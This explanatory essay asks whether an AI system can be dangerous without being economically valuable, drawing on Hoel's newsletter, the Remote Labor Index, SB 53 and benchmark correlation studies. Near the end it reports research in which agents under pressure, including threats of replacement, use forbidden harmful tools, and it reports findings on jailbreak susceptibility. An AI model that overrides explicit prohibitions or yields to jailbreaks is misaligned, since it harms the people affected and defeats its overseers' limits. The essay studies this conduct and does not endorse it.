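# Can an AI system be dangerous without being economically valuable?

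## The question and the background it needs

An AI system's economic value is the money or useful work people get from it. Its danger, here, is its capacity to contribute to a catastrophe, roughly one that causes at least dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. People who think about AI risk disagree about how closely the two are correlated. Many find it obvious that a system capable of that much harm would also be good enough at ordinary work to make someone a lot of money. Others suspect that a system no business would pay for could still be very dangerous. Which view is right affects which AI developers the law should oversee.

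### A complaint from 2024 and a reader's reply

In late July 2024, the American neuroscientist Erik Hoel published *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that AI had introduced a lasting existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) and had delivered almost nothing in return, which he considered a bad trade.

Most of his economic evidence came from that month's press. The Economist had reported that real output per employee was not growing in the median rich country, and that American output per hour was still below its pre-2020 trend. Goldman Sachs had built an index of companies whose earnings stood to gain most from adopting AI, including Walmart and the tax preparer H&R Block. Their shares had not outperformed the wider market since the end of 2022. White-collar employment had kept growing on its earlier trend.

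Hoel also attributed the missing gains to what he calls the supply paradox: the easier it is to train AI to do something, the less that thing is worth. AI learns best where examples are plentiful, and plentiful things, such as internet commentary, tend to be cheap. A rival newsletter, Strange Loop Canon, had already disputed this in *Disruption starts at the margins, but doesn't stop there*, arguing that the quality and variety of data matter as well as the quantity, and that the trades AI disrupts first are a poor guide to the ones it reaches later. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had by then passed $100 million in recurring revenue.

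Hoel used no statistics in the part of his case about danger. He reasoned that humans dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, so creating something equally or more intelligent is risky in the long run. He did not specify when or how the harm would happen. It might come in a hundred years, or through people who use AI to seize power and then lose control of it. He also conceded that the AI of 2024 did not seem to seek power, and that capable AI agents, which would properly test the worry, did not yet exist.

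A reader commented below the essay that if AI ever had a real "P(doom)" (half-joking shorthand for the probability that AI destroys us), "it would also necessarily be able to do economically productive things". For example, the reader could not imagine a high chance of doom from an AI that was not very good at writing code. Someone replied in the same thread that the two should rise together in theory, but so far looked "pretty decoupled", since capabilities had grown a lot and direct economic gains had not. Their example was ChatGPT's effect on schools, where cheating had made take-home essays almost impossible to set and students were not writing any better. This is a real harm without much benefit, but it is far from a catastrophe.

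Other readers criticized a weaker part of Hoel's argument. One pointed out that he was comparing the economic gains of today's AI with the risks of AI a century from now. Another suggested that both are near zero if judged by the present. A third argued that if intelligence is the source of both the usefulness and the risk, then two years of disappointing productivity figures are a reason to think the risk has not risen much either. Hoel cannot rebut this with his data. To show that AI had become dangerous without becoming valuable, he would have needed an example of a dangerous system, and by his own account the danger was still in the future.

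His figures are now out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that the companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Adoption was also climbing quickly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Jobs and productivity had changed much less. American productivity rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup in recent years mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

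The economist Jason Furman reached a similar view of the whole economy using a different method. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the boom in data-centre construction. Construction alone had raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the accompanying stock market gains brought the figure to about 0.6 percent. He thinks AI has begun to make workers a little more productive, but calls the signs debatable.

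"None of the economic impact" is no longer true of what AI companies earn, though it is still partly defensible as a description of national productivity. Hoel was writing about national statistics, while his reader was writing about what an AI can do, and a system can score high on one and low on the other.

### Models, agents and training compute

A *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They run it on an enormous number of examples, and a training procedure keeps adjusting the strengths of the connections inside it so that it makes fewer mistakes. These strengths are called weights, and they are the main part of the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a *system*, which is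 one or more models together with the software around them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that includes a chat window, web access and filters.

An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser, memory and control of a computer. Software feeds the result of each action back to the model as new input, so it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. Hoel said that capable agents did not exist in 2024. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents being used for software engineering, research and customer service, though they were still prone to basic errors. Since then, new models have been able to complete increasingly long software tasks, according to Carollo and colleagues, who cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

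An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Researchers and small companies benefit a lot from this, but the developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Because the copies are on other people's computers, the developer's income may have little to do with how people use them.

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the frontier models of 2023 would not qualify today. Some laws instead define the term by a fixed threshold of training compute.

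*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do 10^26. By the estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and the later Grok 4 used about 5×10^26.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a record-setting training run would use one twenty-fifth as much compute as the record holder two years later, so a definition based on a fixed number of operations matches one based on the best models of the day less and less over time.

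Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

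### Correlation, possibility and timing

Hoel and his reader were arguing about several questions at once, and separating them clears up much of the confusion. One is whether more valuable AI systems tend to be more dangerous. Another is whether a system could be dangerous and have little or no economic value. A third is whether the danger could arrive before the economic effects, even if both arrive eventually.

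A reader who expects an AI system's economic value and danger to be correlated has a strong case. Bengio and colleagues observe that the capabilities that make these systems useful also create the risks. For example, a model that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack.

But the reader wrote "necessarily", which makes this a claim about possibility and, unlike a correlation, allows no exceptions. The programs that run hospitals, airports and banks are worth a great deal, and a fault in one of them can be ruinous, so value and the capacity for damage probably do go together across software as a whole. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is an exception because it can do its victims great damage while earning them nothing.

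Even a very strong correlation between value and danger leaves room for exceptions. As an invented example, suppose we score a thousand systems for both, and each set of scores follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the correlation between them is 0.8, where 1 would mean that they rise in perfect step. We would then expect one or two of the hundred most dangerous systems to fall in the less valuable half. Real AI systems may not be spread out like this, and the worm is no evidence that a dangerous and worthless *AI* exists. But the arithmetic and the worm show that the general trend is not enough to rule one out. That takes an argument about what causing a catastrophe requires, and being unable to imagine such a system is only a start on that argument.

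In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that mass unemployment and human extinction from AI are basically one issue in the likely scenarios. If agents with their own goals become better than people at everything, people lose their wages, political influence, investments and ability to persuade. Yet she allows that either could happen without the other. AI that cared about humans might put everyone out of work without harming anyone, and an extremely competent system might wipe people out before taking their jobs.

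Grace's second exception is narrower than it looks. A system competent enough to exterminate humanity could presumably also do almost any office job. Events in that scenario move too fast for this ability to have an economic effect, but the system still has it, so the reader's claim still holds. A counterexample would have to be a system that could help cause a catastrophe but could do little that anyone would pay for.

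Grace's point is closer to the timing question, on which the history of computers is suggestive. Another of Hoel's readers recalled that heavy spending on information technology in the 1980s and 1990s did not seem to show up in productivity figures. One proposed reason was that businesses first used the new machines to do the old work in the old way, and saw the gains only after they reorganised. The present looks rather similar. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research, but the same paper finds only small effects on national productivity. AI abilities can evidently improve well before output rises. Whether *dangerous* abilities can do so depends on how much an attacker, or a misbehaving system, would need to reorganise first.

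These distinctions matter in practice because several laws place their main duties only on AI developers above a revenue threshold. If danger and economic value were strongly correlated, such a threshold would cover most of the danger but could still miss some, and even one miss may be unacceptable when the harm is catastrophic. The threshold would be sufficient only if dangerous systems from developers below it were practically impossible, or at least so rare that lawmakers could reasonably ignore them. A developer might also build something dangerous while its revenue is still small and cross the threshold only afterwards.

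## What counts as valuable and what counts as dangerous

A revenue threshold depends on what a company earns, while Hoel's reader was talking about whether a dangerous AI would also be able to do productive work. A system can be very capable and earn no revenue, so whether an AI can be dangerous without being economically valuable depends partly on whether "valuable" means earning revenue or being able to do productive work.

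### Four kinds of economic value

"Economically valuable" can mean at least four things. The *developer's revenue* is what customers pay for the system. The *benefit to users* is what the system is worth to the people using it, which economists often measure by the most they would pay for it. The *ability to do paid work* is how many of today's paid jobs the system could do to an acceptable standard, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The *effect on total output* is how much more an economy produces because the system exists.

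Suppose a journalist who usually pays a typist $50 to transcribe an interview uses a free AI model instead. The developer earns nothing, the journalist saves $50, and the model has turned out to be able to do a typist's job. National output does not change at first, because the $50 the journalist saves in producing the article offsets the $50 the typist loses. It rises once the typist finds other paid work.

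Free open-weight models do the same on a much larger scale. Nobody pays for the download, though a developer may earn something by running the model for customers or selling support. Users may benefit a lot, and the model can be nearly as capable as the best ones on sale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model does about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models (those whose weights aren't released) did six or seven months earlier. If those closed models could have helped with a serious cyberattack, the free model can too.

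A model that a company uses only internally has no customers either, but it could still be the company's most capable model. Staff might use it to write software or train a better model, and the benefit would appear later in another product's revenue. Whether the internal model counts as economically valuable can therefore depend on whether we count its own revenue or the whole company's. A large developer has huge sales even if its secret model earns nothing, but a start-up may never have made anything except its secret model.

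Ransomware is a different kind of awkward case. This software scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, and most of it has not involved AI. Suppose a gang extracts $2 million from a group of hospitals, which also lose $20 million in cancelled treatment and repairs. The software brings in revenue and benefits its user, the gang, but everyone else is much worse off. Its effect on output is also unclear, because the cancelled treatment lowers output while the repair bills count towards it.

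If criminal income counts as economic value, then many dangerous systems are valuable because they are dangerous, which leaves little to argue about. Hoel's reader said "economically productive", which ransomware is not. But criminals also buy software, which is a reason to be careful with the phrase "something no one would pay for".

An AI system can be dangerous without earning its developer anything, because a free or unreleased model can have any dangerous ability that a paid one has. It can also be dangerous without being valuable if value means an effect on total output, because hardly any single system visibly changes national statistics. The question is harder if value means the ability to do paid work, which is what Hoel's reader had in mind.

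### The Remote Labor Index

One of the most direct attempts to measure that ability is the Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects worth $143,991 in total. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where businesses hire them. The projects included architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

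An AI agent gets the same client brief and files as the freelancer. For example, the client for one project supplied photographs of a pair of earbuds and asked for a 3D model and five short animations. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is high for a judgement that involves taste. An agent's *automation rate* is the share of projects it passes.

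In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, which would have earned it $1,720. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Many of the failures fell far short of acceptable work. Agents submitted corrupt files, eight seconds of video where the client wanted eight minutes, and drawings in which a house changed from one view to the next. They did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

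The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5, probably because grading was incomplete. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, graders had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the American government restricted access to the model. The two scores match 35 passes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so the graders seem to have finished the set later. Fable 5 was still first in late July on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which does not include the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

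Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that they also had only one hour to finish. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more to run. This is a fair way to test what a model can do with good support, but it makes the results harder to compare with those from 2025.

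AI work can also look more valuable than it is. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and today's agents are bad at that kind of task. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that the humans had passed.

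These scores are very low for such successful products. GitHub Copilot was already earning more than $100 million a year in 2024, over a year before the best agent could complete six of these projects. Products with low scores can still sell well because customers mostly buy help, while the index counts only finished projects. Plenty of designers would pay for an assistant that saved them three hours on every job, even if it never completed one and therefore scored zero.

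The choice of projects also matters. Graders had to be able to see or hear the result in a web browser, so the index leans heavily towards multimedia. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (the programming that a website's users never see) and work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team. Only ten of the projects are public, which makes the index hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI rates it "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

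Scores on other tests of paid work are very different. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing that would take a professional about a day. In February 2026 the best model equalled or beat the professional on 74% of them, when the record on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. A third test, APEX-Agents, uses shorter tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its top score was 30%. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to accompany gains in real usefulness. They add that even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs, because the test tasks come with clear instructions, which real tasks often lack.

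Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, across tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six it covered met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

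We have to choose how able an AI must be before we call it economically valuable, and that choice can decide the argument. If it must be able to complete most freelance projects unaided, then no AI on the July 2026 leaderboard was valuable, and a dangerous one among them would prove Hoel's reader wrong. If it only has to offer help that somebody would pay for, then nearly every AI that works is valuable, and the reader is almost bound to be right. The second standard is closer to what people normally mean, and it is a better test because a dangerous system that failed it would be surprising.

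### Four components of danger

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who is using it and what safeguards surround it. On their account, a more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous. Here we divide danger into four components: capability, propensity, access and the exposure of the target.

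*Capability* is what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. A *dangerous capability* is one that would contribute to a catastrophe if someone used it for that purpose. *Propensity* is how readily the system does the harmful things it can do, either because a user asks or during another task. *Access* covers what the system can reach, such as the internet or laboratory equipment, and who can use the system. *Exposure* is how vulnerable the target is. A power station running old software is more exposed to hackers than one with the latest security updates, and a population with no vaccine is more exposed to a virus.

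OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example because it is clearly capable. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, a second test of this kind. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards customers get. The company also says that the model can find zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, and that this ability creates a need for stronger safeguards.

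The other three components can change while the capability stays the same. Training a model to refuse requests for attacks lowers its propensity to help with them. Limiting the most sensitive uses to vetted security researchers reduces access. If those researchers then use the model to find and fix flaws, potential targets become less exposed, and the same model becomes less dangerous. It would become more dangerous if someone stole its weights.

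Multiplying the four components together would make danger disappear whenever one of them is zero. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a universal formula of this kind because different factors matter in different scenarios. For example, a model's own propensity matters a lot when nobody intends harm and an agent damages something while pursuing its task. It matters much less after a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its tendency to refuse, because the criminal supplies the motive and perhaps the tools.

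Dividing danger up like this also shows how little we can learn about it from the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% of the freelance projects, while a slightly later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. These are different models, and neither is an example of danger without value, because OpenAI sold access to both. But if a system cannot produce an acceptable floor plan, it would clearly be a mistake to conclude that it cannot break into a computer.

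### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It was the first American state law aimed specifically at advanced AI, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

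- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exception resembles a test that safety researchers often apply, called *uplift*, which measures how much an AI system improves a person's chance of success over what they could manage with other tools. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and cases where the model worked with other software but did not materially contribute to the harm.

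The size of the harm is the useful part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the rest would settle some of the question in advance. The definition covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations and designed for general use. A small specialised model that helped someone kill a thousand people would therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the definition. The legislature recognised this gap, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need a further law.

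The single-incident rule has a similar effect. If an AI agent carried out a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. However, the law does cover models that a company keeps to itself. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

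The phrase "foreseeable and material risk" raises another problem, because people use "dangerous" both for how bad something could be and for how bad we should expect it to be. A system's *expected harm* is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, and is otherwise harmless. Its expected harm is 100 deaths a year. Another system causes a hundred fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. Its expected harm is the same, but only the first system could cause a catastrophe.

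Now suppose that better safeguards cut the first system's chance of disaster to one in a million. Its expected harm falls to one death a year, so by that measure it is far safer than the second system, but the worst it could do has not changed. Limits on a model's propensity or on access to it often make a disaster less likely without making it smaller.

People who ask whether an AI "can be dangerous" are usually asking about possible harm, but a regulator deciding where to spend money should also consider expected harm. If we considered only possible harm, we would have to worry about any system that could cause a disaster, however unlikely. SB 53 avoids this by requiring the risk to be foreseeable and material, but it does not set a numerical threshold for either.

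### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre, suspected a mistake because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed these five. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

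Oko was never for sale, and it was not intelligent in any ordinary sense. It detected bright exhaust plumes and sent out a warning. Its capability was slight, and its only relevant propensity was to raise false alarms in unusual light. The danger came almost entirely from the other two of the four components. Its warnings went to the people in charge of a nuclear arsenal, and millions of lives depended on how they responded. The same false alarms would have been a minor nuisance if the satellites had reported to a weather office.

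The Petrov incident was less dangerous than its reputation suggests, because a warning alone would probably not have led the Soviet Union to launch. Accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world assume that Soviet leaders were ready to launch as soon as a warning arrived, but their forces were organised mainly to survive an American attack and then retaliate. This supports the general point, since the danger was limited by how the Soviet military planned to respond to a warning, not by how clever the warning system was.

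Taken literally, the question seems to have an answer in Oko, a machine that earned nothing and could do no job an ordinary employer would pay for, but might have contributed to the worst catastrophe in history. A system doesn't have to be intelligent to be that dangerous. The same could happen with AI, as Sienicki and Sienicki suggest when they warn that fairly limited systems can be hard to control once people connect them to important decisions.

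But Oko is an unsatisfying example. We could make a coin dangerous in the same way by agreeing to launch the missiles if it came up heads, but nearly all of the danger would come from the missiles and the foolish agreement. When people ask whether an AI could be dangerous without being valuable, they usually want to know whether the abilities that make it dangerous would also make it useful. Oko has no abilities of that kind, so it is mostly irrelevant to that question.

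Oko also had some value to its user. The Soviet government built it to get early warning of an attack, which is a benefit even if it never produces revenue. Governments do not normally put a machine in such a sensitive position unless they think it is useful. Oko's role in warning of an attack made it both dangerous and, in the government's view, useful.

Oko's revenue, number of users and computing power would all have been useless as warning signs. Regulating what militaries, power companies and hospitals connect to their most critical systems, whatever the software, would be a better way to prevent similar incidents. That is reasonable, but it would not address a model whose abilities are dangerous in the hands of anyone who downloads it.

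The table below sorts four real systems by value and danger. Value here means revenue or the ability to do paid work. GPT-6 Astra is both valuable and dangerous, since OpenAI sells it for professional work and it can clearly attack software. GitHub Copilot in 2024 was valuable but not dangerous. It earned a lot and mainly suggested code to programmers, which would have given an attacker little help towards a catastrophe. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was neither, because it could only play Go. Oko is listed as dangerous but not valuable only because there is no equally clear example that uses AI, and because the definition of value used here excludes what it was worth to the Soviet government.

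| | Little danger of catastrophe | Serious danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **High economic value** | GitHub Copilot in 2024 | GPT-6 Astra |
| **Low economic value** | AlphaGo | Oko in 1983 (not an AI system) |

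## The case that usefulness and danger rise together

Hoel's reader supported the word "necessarily" with a single example: an AI capable of dooming us would surely be good at writing code. A fuller version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One general ability explains most of the difference between AI systems, whatever task we give them.
2. A catastrophic act takes the same planning, coding and scientific skill as a lot of paid work.
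3. Anyone who builds a system with that much skill will sell it.
4. So the dangerous systems will be among the valuable ones.

The first two premises concern what AI systems can do. If they are true, a dangerous system could do paid work even if nobody uses it for that. Only premise 3 links that ability to revenue, so a law with a revenue threshold depends on it, although Hoel's reader does not need it.

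### One ability or many

Researchers test premise 1 by running many models on the same benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) and comparing how the models rank on each. The *rank correlation* between two benchmarks is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. Psychologists find the same pattern in people's test scores, and it is the main reason they talk about general intelligence.

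Most of these benchmarks resemble exams, while the argument is about paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) helps connect the two. It covers 421 models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and includes four benchmarks made of economic tasks. Those four correlate with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. However, far fewer than 421 models have scores on the economic benchmarks, so the evidence for this link is limited.

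The main doubt about premise 1 is about why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models have many of them because customers want many and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but only the contingent world would allow a developer to build a model that was brilliant at hacking and useless at everything else.

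Epoch AI found weak evidence that a model's mix of abilities depends on what its developer prioritises. One weighted combination of scores captured about half the variation in its data. The next combination, which was only borderline significant, distinguished Anthropic's Claude models. They were good at working as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on agents. Specialised models are a clearer example. Epoch warns that they may score badly on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, despite being very capable in their own field.

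A defender of premise 1 can reply that separate abilities cost money to build, and that customers provide most of it. A developer who trained only the dangerous abilities would give up the income that normally pays for training. That makes such a system unlikely, but the lost income is a weaker obstacle for a government, or for anyone whose specialised model is cheap to train.

### The skills an attacker needs

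To break into a water company's network, an attacker might have to read unfamiliar code, find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and fix the program when it fails. Security firms pay people to do each of these tasks. Premise 2 generalises from cases like this.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between general capability and dangerous knowledge as part of a study of AI safety tests. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measured how capable a model was. They combined 12 general benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely other tests followed it. One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

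The more capable models had more hazardous knowledge, with rank correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these as negative numbers because they count hazardous knowledge as a low safety score. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. Hazardous knowledge correlated about as strongly with training compute, at 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857 respectively, among the models for which they had compute figures.

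Those models are now very old, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 12 commercial models 3,773 questions, most of them on ordinary biology and chemistry and only 304 on specific hazards. Ranking the models on those 304 gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. Some of that agreement is automatic, since the 304 are part of the whole set, but they make up only 8 percent of it.

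Answering exam questions is very different from carrying out an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested more than 30 leading systems on practical tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows useful and hazardous skills improving over the same period. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. Success at apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent to 50 percent. The best models also went from scoring below human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments to scoring almost 90 percent higher than them. Scores on simplified self-replication tasks rose too.

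Trends like these can mislead, because any two things that improve with time will correlate. Among primary school children, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but the tallest ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know the most words. Epoch gives the same warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. The warning also applies to Jin and colleagues, whose 12 models span 41 months of releases. Ren and colleagues have a related problem with model size, since their models ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest then available to download.

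A fairer check is to compare models released around the same time. Open-weight models are useful for this because they trail closed ones. Epoch AI puts the lag in general capability at four months on average since January 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. So open-weight models lag about as much in hacking as in general capability, perhaps slightly more, which is roughly what premise 2 predicts.

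Hazardous skills can still improve suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The comparison uses only cybersecurity benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether Mythos Preview's general ability improved as much.

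Harmful work may also require only some of the abilities that paid work requires, which is a more serious problem for premise 2. A freelancer designing a house has to understand what the client wants, look at the drawings, and keep the house consistent from one drawing to the next. An attacker can do without most of that, so a system might be able to carry out an attack but fail at the job.

The best reply is that the dangerous capability sells well by itself. Programming is an obvious example, as GitHub Copilot's early sales show. But this reply holds only if an attack takes about as much skill as customers would pay for, and some steps may take less. Epoch distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it. Mythos Preview was far ahead at exploiting flaws, but weaker models were already good at finding them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open-weight models can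 recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they had used before.

### Whether the builder will sell

Premise 3 has the most obvious exceptions. Some developers give their models away, as with AISI's two open-weight models. Others hold a model back *because* it is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could secure important software before attackers had anything similar. A more cautious developer might have kept it to itself. In such cases greater danger can mean less revenue, because the case for not selling a model widely grows with the harm it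 could do.

But Mythos Preview was worth a lot to the companies that had it. Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. A developer that withholds such a model gives up money that customers would pay, though it may sell the model or a successor later.

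This reply is convincing if value means ability or benefit to users, but fairly weak if it means revenue. It also works better for withheld models than for free ones, because the high price a free model could sell for doesn't bring its developer any closer to a revenue threshold. Premise 3 is therefore the weakest of the three, although it is the only one essential to a revenue threshold.

### Whether more capable systems behave better

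All of this evidence concerns capability. Danger also depends on propensity, and the evidence on that looks very different.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 5,874 simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. In each task, an agent has two tools that could do the job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool fails every time, through no fault of the agent, which must then keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Up to 12 messages increase the pressure on the agent, for example by shortening the deadline or threatening to replace it. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point, averaged over the four fields.

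OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both among the leading models of 2025, but o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5 percent of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0 percent. Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 75.2 percent. Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was only about 0.10. Because the ratings reflect users' preferences, they are a reasonable stand-in for a model's appeal to customers.

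Twelve models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The scores also depend on details that shouldn't matter. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

Other studies measure slightly different behaviour and disagree about the direction of the relationship:

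- Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat *easier* to trick with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The correlations between capability and resistance ran from −0.28 to −0.43.
- Jin and colleagues found that models with more scientific knowledge were *better* at resisting repeated harmful requests. The correlation was 0.56, but its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.88, and models with similar knowledge differed widely.
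- AISI found that capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.
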